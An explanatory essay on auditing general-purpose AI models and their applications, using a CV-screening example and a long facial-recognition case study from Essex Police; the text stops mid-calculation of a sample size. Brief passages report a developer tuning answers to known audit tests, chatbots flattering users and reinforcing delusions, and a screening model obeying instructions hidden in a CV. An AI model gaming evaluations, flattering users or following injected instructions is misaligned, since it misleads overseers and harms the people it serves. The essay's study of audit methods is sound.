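# Auditing general-purpose AI models and the applications built on them

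## What can be audited: the model, the application and the organisation

In an audit, an independent auditor systematically gathers and weighs evidence about a system or an organisation, then reports the findings to those who need them. Accountants audit company finances, and inspectors audit workplace safety. Auditing of AI is a younger practice. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues, and much of the work that followed dealt with systems that do one job, such as sorting job applications or supporting a medical diagnosis. General-purpose models, by contrast, serve many tasks and are usually used by parties other than their developer. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots, which produce text in response to text.

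An employer receives more job applications than its staff can read, so it subscribes to a screening tool from a software vendor. For each applicant, the tool sends the CV, the job description and a page of instructions to a language model that a third company trained and rents out over the internet. The model returns a score with a few lines of reasons. Recruiters work down from the highest score and stop when they have enough people to interview. The employer then hires an auditor and asks whether the AI is fair.

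When an employer asks whether the AI that scores its job applicants' CVs is biased, the auditor first has to decide on the target of evaluation, meaning the exact thing to test and the thing the conclusion will be about. The employer could mean the language model, which the auditor might test by sending it thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. It could mean the vendor's tool, whose instructions may tell the model to mark down gaps in employment, a rule that would hurt many mothers however the model treats names. It could mean its own hiring, where skewed scores matter much more if recruiters read only twenty CVs than if they read them all. Or it may be worried about whether anyone at the vendor would notice if the scores went wrong, which is a question about an organisation. A reassuring answer to one of these questions does not answer the others.

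Ashby, which sells recruiting software, tells its customers that contracts bar its sub-processors from training models on customer data, and that an independent third party has carried out a bias audit. A careful customer would ask which part of the product that audit covered. The prototype in United Nations University's *AI Assisted CV Screening* lets a recruiter assess the same candidate with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others, so the tool may need separate testing with each model.

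### The chain from training to use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring after release. A division into four parts is more useful to auditors, because each part produces something they can test.

| Link | In the hiring case | Who controls it | Who can see inside it |
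|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The language model itself | Model provider | Model provider; outsiders too, if it publishes the weights |
| Model offered as a service | The same model with the provider's filters and monitoring around it | Model provider | Model provider; customers see what goes in and what comes out |
| Application | The screening tool | Vendor (the downstream provider) | Vendor, apart from the model; the employer sees scores and reasons |
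| Deployment context | Recruiters filling one vacancy with the tool's help | Employer (the deployer) | Employer; applicants learn only the result |

The model provider first trains a model for weeks or months on a very large body of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge. The provider then trains it further on chosen examples, human ratings and answers that a computer can check, to make it useful and steer it towards the outputs the provider wants. The result is a large set of numbers called weights. Some providers publish the weights. Others keep them private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. Providers that sell access this way can add safeguards against harmful use, such as input and output filters or account monitoring, to the refusals the model learned in training. A vendor that downloads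 published weights and runs them on its own machines gets the trained refusals but not the provider's filters.

An application is a product or service that uses a model for particular users and purposes. Its scaffold is everything around the model, including instructions, retrieved data, tools, filters and the interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" only for the software that lets a model plan, pursue goals and act, but an auditor needs the wider sense because even routine components matter. For example, the program that converts PDFs to text may garble one applicant's CV but not another's.

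Components also affect each other. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical mental-health chatbot for a company's staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a bought-in classifier labels the case a crisis, and the language model, now given a crisis plan, writes a reply to match. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report, even if no single component malfunctioned.

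The deployment context comprises the users, the task, the people affected and the human oversight. One product can have many such contexts. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports on a study of 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, all assessed by a single vendor's tool. Pooling such data can hide bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examines recommendations by the vendor pymetrics, argues that each position should be analysed separately. It gives the analogy of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, whose overall selection rates could still look acceptable.

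A hiring tool's output does not determine who gets the job. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, therefore traces candidates through several stages of recruitment instead of testing one algorithm. The distinction matters in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal lawsuit in which applicants say that a vendor's software screened them out unfairly. According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, Workday has replied that its tools make no hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. An auditor who examined only Workday's software could not check whether customers keep full control, because the customers hold the evidence.

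A deployed configuration is one model version with one scaffold in one deployment context. It is the smallest unit an auditor can call "fair" or "safe" and be describing something that actually happens to people. A new model version, a reworded instruction or a different vacancy creates a new configuration, and whether the old finding still holds for it is an empirical question.

No organisation in the supply chain can see all of it, and each sees little beyond the parties it has contracts with. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon", a term from Cobbe, Veale and Singh. *Position is Power* (2025) explains why it makes bias hard to trace. Each organisation can add standing instructions to the model but can read only its own. If outputs begin to disadvantage some group, the organisation cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, those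 someone added earlier, or the combination. Neumann and Singh point out that publishing a model's weights gives only limited help, because the scaffold around the model can stay closed.

A governance audit examines the procedures, controls and responsibilities of the organisation that develops the model, such as how it sources training data, who can stop a release, and whether it warns customers before it changes the product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of the leading developers must examine governance. They call it an "abstraction error" to examine one component and draw conclusions about the whole. They also note that a model can do harm without reaching a customer, for example if it is stolen or used inside the company.

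Mökander and colleagues propose auditing the developer, the model and the application in three coordinated layers. They also considered governance audits of downstream companies, but left them out as too hard to carry out across so many small companies. The omission is reasonable, though it means that no layer clearly covers the employer's worry about the vendor.

### Kinds of audit

The same 2023 paper collects several distinctions from earlier work, and two of them affect almost everything an auditor does.

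A compliance audit checks its target against an existing standard, while a risk audit asks more openly how the system works and what could go wrong. New York City, for example, requires independent bias audits of automated tools that inform employment decisions, so an auditor of a screening tool has a rule to check against. An auditor of the underlying language model usually has no such rule, because customers decide what the model is used for. Mökander and colleagues conclude that compliance audits alone will not give adequate assurance for language models. They assign risk audits to the developer and the model, and compliance audits mainly to the application. Standards for such models had barely appeared when they wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that a small number of regulatory regimes are starting to turn developers' risk-management practices into legal requirements,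 so the compliance side of model auditing has grown since.

Before release, an auditor can prevent some harms and warn downstream providers about uses for which the model is unsuited, but has to guess how people will use it. After release, the auditor can examine how people actually use the model and what effects it has. Audits at this stage may be done once, at intervals or continuously.

Audit findings about AI systems can quickly go out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When the researchers repeated the tests on the same API endpoint two months later, the behaviour had completely reversed. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit report should list the assumptions its findings depend on, and that the findings should lapse when one of those assumptions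 fails, which can happen within days or weeks. For the screening tool, the list should include the model version and the text of the instructions.

Mökander and colleagues also distinguish internal audits, done by a unit that reports to the company's own board, from external audits, done by third parties. They separately distinguish adversarial audits, which outsiders conduct without privileged access, from collaborative ones. They favour audits that are external and collaborative. Outsiders working alone can seldom examine a closed system in depth, while insiders have reasons to overlook problems. Collaboration does bring the auditor closer to the company, and they concede that people may reasonably doubt how independent such an auditor remains.

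### What the auditor may look at

How much an auditor can find out depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what each kind of access makes possible.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. This is enough for test sets, paired CVs and many attempts to provoke bad behaviour. However, the auditor cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer that knows the tests can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

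White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights, observe the activity inside the network as it processes an input, and train the model further. The auditor can then search for failures much more efficiently and check whether a little extra training brings out abilities that ordinary prompting does not. There are many levels of access between black-box and white-box. In one, auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights.

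Access to the developer's records, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, covers documentation, code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. It lets the auditor trace a fault back to a dataset or a decision. Access to records and access to the model are separate permissions that can be granted in any order, so an auditor may read every internal report without ever querying the model, or hold the weights and know nothing about the data. Definitions also vary. Mökander and colleagues use "white-box" for the fullest access, including to documents, facilities and staff, so a contract that promises white-box access should say what the term covers.

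*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least access to outputs, because they give concrete evidence about the specific system and the results are sure to match how it behaves in practice. This is true of whatever the auditor actually queried, but an auditor can easily query one thing and report on another, as can happen with general chatbots.

### The general chatbot

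ChatGPT is an application in the terms above, although people often call it a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other software. Unlike other applications, ChatGPT has no single intended purpose (the use for which a supplier designs and offers a system), which makes it harder to audit.

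An application's scaffold has measurable effects. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to identical questions sent to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chat products and the matching APIs, covering seven systems and nine benchmarks. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and gave more consistent results when the researchers repeated a question. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, by 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost to it in the chat product, by 90.8% to 93.9%. The margins are small and the sample was only 200 questions, but an employer looking for the fairer of the two would have chosen a different model depending on which scores it used.

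The researchers then added publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions to their API requests. The average gap in accuracy, ignoring direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same model version, so some of the difference may come from the model rather than the layers around it.

Auditors can't apply a constant correction to API results to estimate how the chat product behaves, either. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice the intensity of harmful behaviour, such as flattery and the reinforcement of delusions, in ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the chat product. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the intensity was higher in the chat product. The study covered only 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and its human graders agreed only moderately. Still, OpenAI's documentation presents the endpoints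 used in the study as a way to evaluate the chat models' behaviour.

The boundary also depends on the observer. As Neumann and Singh put it, one party's component can be another party's application, and the same chatbot can be both. A recruiter who has no screening tool may paste forty CVs into ChatGPT and ask for the best five, in which case there is no vendor. OpenAI supplies the model and most of the scaffold for no particular purpose, so the purpose comes from the recruiter's one-sentence prompt, which the employer may never see.

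## How a single-purpose system is audited: facial recognition

Auditors have tested facial recognition for longer than they have tested language models, and they now follow a fairly standard procedure. In *Gender Shades* (2018), an early landmark, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions, and that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This suggests, but does not prove, that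 publicity pushed the named companies to improve.

Police forces need software for a different job, identifying people. A system can be poor at guessing gender and good at matching faces, so *Gender Shades* is weak evidence about police cameras, although Jennings's *Equality impact assessment* (2026) for Essex Police cites it in that context. More direct evidence comes from the National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, which tested NEC's NeoFace software for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, following ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems. The laboratory has since tested two more products in much the same way.

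### The use, the version and the test set

The auditor starts by stating what the system is used for. In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for, and raises an alert when two faces are similar enough. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer submits a still image of an unknown person and the software returns the most similar faces from a database.

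A wrong match harms different people in these two uses. On the street, an officer may stop a passer-by who is not on any list. In a database search, someone whose old custody photograph is in the database can become a suspect, while the unknown person in the image is unharmed. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* mentions a man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software confused him with another person of south Asian heritage.

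The auditor then specifies which version of the system to test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, which the police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers the live system that Essex Police run from vans.

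The next step is to build a test set that resembles the intended use. For the original NEC test, the team recruited 401 people aged 12 to 76 from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. In July and August 2022, the recruits walked repeatedly past police cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff, among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. Barcodes on their badges recorded who was in front of the camera on each of 3,988 walks. The team also saved the video, so the laboratory could later run Corsight's software on it without bringing anyone back. About 180,000 custody photographs of other people, which the laboratory calls filler images, served as wrong answers the software might pick. They were balanced across Asian, Black and White men and women, with around 30,000 images of each group. For Cognitec, the laboratory used still photographs of the same 401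 people, including selfies and phone pictures.

The test differed from real use in some ways. All five days were bright and sunny, and the team asked participants not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. The still photographs were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory warns that images in real investigations vary in quality and may need a different setting.

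### Errors and the match threshold

The laboratory measures two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of walks by people on the watchlist that produce an alert for the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of walks by people not on the watchlist that produce an alert. To measure both, the laboratory ran the same video twice. In one run the watchlist held the 401 participants and the filler images, so every walk should have produced a match. In the other it held only the filler images, so every match was false.

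Both rates depend on the match threshold. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and it raises an alert only if the score reaches the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts and misses more wanted people. The National Physical Laboratory reports this trade-off for Corsight:

| Match threshold | True positive rate | False alerts in the test | False positive rate, 180,000 images | Expected with 18,000 images | Expected with 1,800 images |
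|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

The laboratory calculated the last two columns by scaling down results from a watchlist far longer than any police force has used. It tested with a long list to get enough false alerts to study. The software compares each passer-by with every image on the list. If one comparison with a wrong image has a small chance p of reaching the threshold, the chance of at least one false match among N images is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is very close to N × p when the result is small. A list one tenth as long therefore gives about one tenth as many false alerts. The true positive rate hardly changes,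 because the right image is still on the list.

Suppose 10,000 people who are not on the watchlist walk past a camera set to threshold 55. The police should expect about 1.8 false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000 images, and about 0.18 with 1,800 images. An officer about to stop someone would want to know what share of alerts are wrong, which also depends on how many wanted people walk past. If five did, the software would find four or five of them at the laboratory's 89% rate. More than a quarter of all alerts would then be false with the longer list, and about 4% with the shorter one.

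These estimates are imprecise. The 0.17% rate at threshold 55 is based on seven false alerts from only three people, and its standard error is 0.13 percentage points. If the true rate were two standard errors higher, the 10,000 passers-by would set off about 4.3 false alerts with the longer list instead of 1.8.

### Comparing groups and applying a standard

After setting a threshold, the auditor compares the rates between groups of people. The results can depend heavily on the threshold, as the National Physical Laboratory found with Cognitec's software. At 0.8, on a scale that runs up to 1, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. At 0.9 there were no false positives in any group, but a gap opened in the share of subjects the software found, which was 98% for Asian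 subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects.

Without a threshold, the groups hardly differed. The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A vendor might quote that figure, but a search without a threshold always returns a list of faces, and if the person is not in the database, every face on it is wrong.

The laboratory also checked how much the choice of search images affects who appears on these lists. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the wrong candidates ranked first and White men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, Black women made up 9% and White men 29%. It concluded that the mix of people the police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. An auditor with only the software cannot measure that mix.

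For Corsight at threshold 55, true positive rates ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men, a difference the National Physical Laboratory found was not statistically significant. The false alerts at that threshold came from one Asian man, one Black woman and one Black man, too few people to measure how much false alert rates differ between groups. At threshold 40, which produced more false alerts, the false alert rate was 0.3% for White subjects, 3.3% for Asian subjects, 7.0% for Black subjects and 10.2% for Black women.

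The size of the test matters because of how the laboratory defines fairness. It calculates a rate for each person and then averages those rates within a group. This is sound, because ten walks by one person are not ten independent pieces of evidence, but it leaves only 60 rates to average for Black women, for example. The laboratory counts a difference between groups as equitable if it is not statistically significant. A smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference, so software would pass it more easily. Someone reading "equitable" in a report like this should check how many people and errors the judgement is based on.

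The laboratory can still judge the software equitable when a difference is statistically significant, if it makes no practical difference to the people affected. To decide that, it uses guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, which suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. For Black women at threshold 50, the expected rate is about 1 in 375 with an 18,000-image watchlist and about 1 in 3,700 with 1,800 images. The laboratory therefore judges the software at that threshold to be inequitable with the longer watchlist and equitable with the shorter one.

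At threshold 55 with 18,000 images, the false alert rate for Black women scales to 0.083%, just within the limit. All the false alerts behind that figure came from one woman, and its standard error is as large as the rate. The criteria set no minimum for true positives, so a system that found very few wanted people could still pass.

### The same product on the street in Essex

Essex Police have used Corsight's software since August 2024, always at threshold 55. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested it in use and published the results in *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026). In February 2025, 188 actors of varied age, sex and ethnicity walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during a live police operation. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*,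 the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. The laboratory's figure at the same threshold was 89%.

The two teams tested different things under one product name. The laboratory ran what it calls a technology evaluation, using stored video from London and Cardiff in summer. The Cambridge team tested something much closer to a deployed configuration, with Essex's own cameras and settings, in winter. The software may also have differed, since Jennings dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, three months after the walks in Chelmsford. Filming conditions certainly matter, as the true positive rate in the laboratory's own results ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, but that nine-point range is much smaller than the gap of nearly 39 points between the two teams' results.

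Limited evidence from Essex's own records fits the lower figure. During an operation in Southend in October 2024, the system raised five alerts, one of them false. Officers later reran the footage with the threshold at 40 and got four more alerts, which on inspection appeared to be people on the watchlist. If they were, the live system had found four of eight people on the watchlist. Eight people are far too few to estimate a rate, and nobody knows how many others the software missed at both settings.

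The Cambridge team also found that the system was more likely to correctly identify men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. Jennings estimates that, out of 100 Black people and 100 White people, it would correctly identify about ten more of the Black people. Unlike the laboratory, the Cambridge team found the ethnic difference statistically significant. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender walking past cameras set up as they were in Essex was more likely to be identified if they were Black.

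The false positives are harder to interpret. According to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, four of the six involved Black people, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations. If the six were independent, four or more would involve Black people by chance about 3% of the time. They may not have been independent, because one person can set off several false alerts, as happened in the laboratory's test. The Cambridge researchers called the imbalance "suggestive rather than conclusive". Jennings's more reassuring summary of the same study for the police is that there was no disparity in incorrect identifications.

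Nobody has publicly explained the gap in true positives between the two studies, 50.7% in one and 89% in the other. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that an independent committee in Essex advised the police not to ignore either study and to ask the two teams together why their results differed. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* compares the studies on fairness but does not address the gap.

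### What the police did

Essex Police stopped using the cameras on 26 August 2025 and have given two reasons. In their public account of the studies, they say they paused because of the Cambridge findings. Jennings also links the pause to three false alerts in the preceding nine days. One came from a watchlist image of 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected. Another scored 55.19, just over the threshold. The third, from a side-on photograph of a missing child, scored 75.46.

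The last case shows why the quality of the watchlist matters. In the laboratory's test, no false alert scored above 61, but the watchlists held custody photographs. The police also use pictures from families, and a threshold that eliminates false alerts with one kind of image may not do so with another.

The force then raised the minimum size of a face in the live video from 50 to 60 pixels, set a minimum of 100 pixels for watchlist images, and asked Corsight to reduce the bias the Cambridge team had found. Corsight says it has done so. These changes may well be improvements, but the Cambridge figures are for a configuration that Essex no longer uses. If Corsight altered the algorithm itself, the laboratory's figures for Apollo 4 may not apply to the current software either.

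The Cambridge researchers had suggested lowering the threshold below 55. The force consulted Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, who advised against going above 55 or, except in unusual circumstances, below 50. A threshold of 51 was possible, but Taylor thought a gain of 1.7 points in identifications was not necessarily worth a rise of 0.23 points in false alarms. The force kept the threshold at 55.

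The 0.23-point increase in the false positive rate must come from the laboratory's 180,000-image watchlist, because with 18,000 images the rate at threshold 50 is only about 0.05%. Essex's watchlists average about 2,000 images. By the laboratory's scaling rule, the extra false alerts would be 90 times rarer there, or about one for every 39,000 faces, while the gain in identifications would stay the same. The laboratory judged thresholds of 50 and 45 equitable for a list of 1,800 images. The two studies' findings on the threshold therefore differ less than the police account suggests, though the extra false alerts at a lower setting would probably fall mostly on Black women.

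The force's operational records don't settle the question. Before the pause, it had scanned about 2.6 million faces in 76 deployments and recorded four false alerts. The laboratory's rate, scaled to 2,000 images, would predict about 50. The difference may be due to the small number of people behind the laboratory's rate, the mix of faces on its watchlist, or mistakes that officers never noticed. The number of faces scanned is also uncertain. Essex Police elsewhere give "more than 108,000" for the same 76 deployments, although the Southend operation alone accounted for 39,401.

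The records contain even less about missed matches, since nobody counts the wanted people who walk past without an alert. Researchers need actors to measure misses, because they know when each actor passes the camera. The force's own review found no sign of ethnic disparity after alerts, stops or arrests, but the force does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it cannot work out whether the system finds Black people on the list more often than others. Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that the cameras had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. That result does not show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

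### Evidence from the wrong test

Before either study appeared, Essex had relied on test results for different software. In an earlier impact assessment, it said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to achieve equal false positive rates across groups. According to Biometric Update, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from the laboratory's test of NEC's algorithm. In *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025), the group also accused the force of starting to use the cameras without formal or detailed testing. Computer Weekly reports that the force replied that it was still evaluating the system and had commissioned the laboratory and Cambridge to test it.

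The criticism about the threshold is right, because each vendor's software produces scores on its own scale. The National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. At a threshold of 0.70, Cognitec's software returned a false match in 32.6% of searches for people who were not in the database. Corsight's produced no false alerts above 61 out of 100. The tests used different kinds of image, but the results differ so much that a safe threshold for one product can't be assumed safe for another.

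Essex also had test results from Corsight's supplier file, including a 2022 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It found that the software wrongly judged photographs of two different people to show the same person at rates between 5 and 11 in 10,000 across four groups. Jennings presents the narrow spread as evidence of fairness, but it is little help in judging the software at the stricter threshold of 55, where the laboratory's results imply a rate closer to one in 100 million per comparison. The institute had set its threshold so that about one in 1,000 pairs of different people would match. At that setting, a passer-by compared with 2,000 watchlist images would set off about two false matches on average, so no police force could use it on the street.

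### What the procedure takes as given

Four things must be in place before the procedure can start. The first is a purpose. The police had decided to look for people on a list, so the laboratory could work out whom a wrong match would harm. The second is a known population of inputs, in this case faces in front of a camera, which a few hundred volunteers can represent. Even with inputs this narrow, tests in London and Chelmsford gave very different results.

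The auditor also needs a definition of error, which is simple here because each actor either is or is not the person in the matched photograph. The last requirement is a standard of acceptance, such as the College of Policing's 1 in 1,000. Without one, the laboratory could have reported rates but not judged whether they were good enough. A general-purpose model comes with none of the four, because its users decide what to do with it after the developer has built it.

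## Why this procedure does not fit a general-purpose model

Suppose the employer in the hiring case asked the National Physical Laboratory to test the language model behind its screening tool the way it tests face-matching software. The laboratory would first have to write down what the model is for. The employer uses it to score CVs, but other customers use it for other things. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, mention hiring, children's stories, legal documents and programming. A story can be unsuitable for a young reader, a legal draft can contain invented facts or expose a client's secrets, and a program can have a security hole. The laboratory could pick one of these uses, but its findings would cover only that use, not the model in general.

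### Purpose and inputs

An auditor can't say whom a model's mistakes would harm without knowing what the model is for. The answer can change with the use, even if the output stays the same. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes a summary of a police incident report that looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern.

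This problem affects two established kinds of audit, which Mökander and colleagues call functionality audits and impact audits. A functionality audit examines what a system is for, so it needs a specific application with a purpose. An impact audit examines a system's effects on people and the environment, so it needs a specific system whose effects the auditor can observe. A model that nobody has yet built into anything gives the auditor neither. Some of its effects, such as the electricity used in training, do not depend on what customers do with it. But discrimination, the employer's worry, depends on the use and on local law, and Mökander and colleagues doubt that an auditor can say much about it from the model alone.

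A general-purpose model also has no known population of inputs, unlike a police camera. It accepts any text in any language, and often images and sound too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger "super-population". Margins of error calculated this way are meaningful only if the questions represent that larger population, and for a general-purpose model nobody can say what belongs in it.

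An auditor could sample what people actually type. WildBench, one of the tests reviewed in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,024 tasks chosen from more than a million logged chatbot conversations. This gives the auditor a real population, the people who used those chatbots during the logging. But the score averages over whatever those people asked, which may include hardly any CV screening. The mix of requests also changes, because creating a new application can take no more than writing a prompt, as Relins and Birks point out.

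### Errors and pass marks

Developers of single-purpose systems can define error with little extra work, because they train on examples with known answers and keep some back for testing. Providers of general-purpose models first train them to predict text, and predicting text well is weak evidence that a model will choose the right people to interview.

A CV-screening model could invent a qualification, mark down women, or obey an instruction that an applicant has hidden in a CV. Each fault needs its own test, and a model can pass one and fail another. Longer outputs are harder to judge. Relins and Birks note that a summary can mislead by leaving out important evidence, even if every sentence is true. A model might also call one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed", a bias that no error rate would capture. Relins and Birks also cite Bai and colleagues, who found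 that models that passed standard tests of explicit bias still linked race with crime in indirect tests.

A computer can check some outputs, but an output that passes may still be unfit for use. In a 2025 study by Rein, this was often true of code that passed its automated tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that open-ended tasks usually have no simple criterion for passing, and that judging the results takes expertise and a lot of reviewers' time.

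A general-purpose model also lacks a pass mark. The College of Policing could suggest a limit on false alerts because it knew what officers do after one. No single limit on invented facts would make sense, because a children's story needs them and they are a serious fault in a legal document. Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue that regulators who target the model itself are left with technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm. The researchers would accept rules based on these properties only as a last resort, for severe and plausible harms that come from the technology itself.

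### What the developer cannot know at release

Nobody specifies a general-purpose model's abilities one by one, so a customer can find an ability that the provider never tested for. Such a model might turn out, a year after release, to be good at drafting contracts, whereas face-matching software will not. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, finds that new capabilities are often difficult to predict "even for developers". Abilities have also improved because models can use more computing power while working on an answer. An auditor who tested a model with little computing power may have missed what the same weights can do with more. Mökander and colleagues conclude that auditing has to continue after release.

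The developer also rarely sees what people eventually do with the model. A company that makes a single-purpose system knows its final use and often works on it with the customer, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out. Another company can train a general-purpose model further for a new task without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer may not know either. A developer that sells access through an API receives the text of each request, but can't tell from a request to score a CV how recruiters use the score. A developer that publishes the weights doesn't even receive the requests that people send to their own copies.

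### Why a model test cannot settle how an application behaves

Vishwarupe and colleagues put the problem in a formula. Their subject is alignment, roughly whether a system behaves as the people who build and use it want, but the reasoning applies to any behaviour. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold and C is the deployment context. The letter f stands for whatever process turns these three into behaviour. Nobody can write f down, and the argument requires only that it depends on S or C as well as on M.

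Their example is a pair of clinical tools with identical weights. Tool A passes the user's question straight to the model and returns the first answer. Tool B has instructions that make the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, tool A answers the question as asked, while tool B first requests the missing information.

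Suppose an auditor tests the model on its own and it scores, say, 92%. Both tools contain the same weights, so any rule that predicts a tool's behavior from the model's score would make the same prediction for both. Because the tools behave differently, that prediction would be wrong for at least one of them. Adding questions to the test would not help, since both tools would share those results too. The auditor would have to hold the scaffold and context fixed, or show that they make no difference.

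The argument is valid, but it doesn't show how much the scaffold and context matter. If f hardly changed with S and C, a model test would be a good guide in practice. Only experiments can settle that. When Vishwarupe and colleagues ran one, the same scaffold greatly changed one model's answers but had no measurable effect on another's.

An auditor can't test M alone, either. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a model produces a probability for each possible next piece of text, and that separate settings determine how the system picks from them. The auditor has to choose those settings and the wording of the question, so a "model test" is a test of f(M, S₀, C₀), where S₀ is a very thin scaffold and C₀ is an artificial context. The result is real, but it applies to a configuration that few customers use.

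Vishwarupe and colleagues also say that evidence from one level, such as the model, gives an "upper bound" for claims about a higher level, such as the deployed system. That can't be right in general. A scaffold can make behaviour better or worse, so the model's score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the system's score. In their own example, the scaffold makes tool B more careful than the bare model.

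### How large a complete test would be

An auditor might respond by testing the model in every setting that matters. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from a real audit. Suppose a model recommends 30% of men and 28% of women for interview, and the auditor wants to detect that difference. Select Statistics, which publishes an online sample-size calculator, gives the usual formula for comparing two separate groups:

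n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of trials per group, where a trial is one CV sent and one decision returned. The two interview rates are p₁ and p₂. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The value z₂ = 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. Then:

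n = 2.8² × (0.21 + 0.2016) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 8,070

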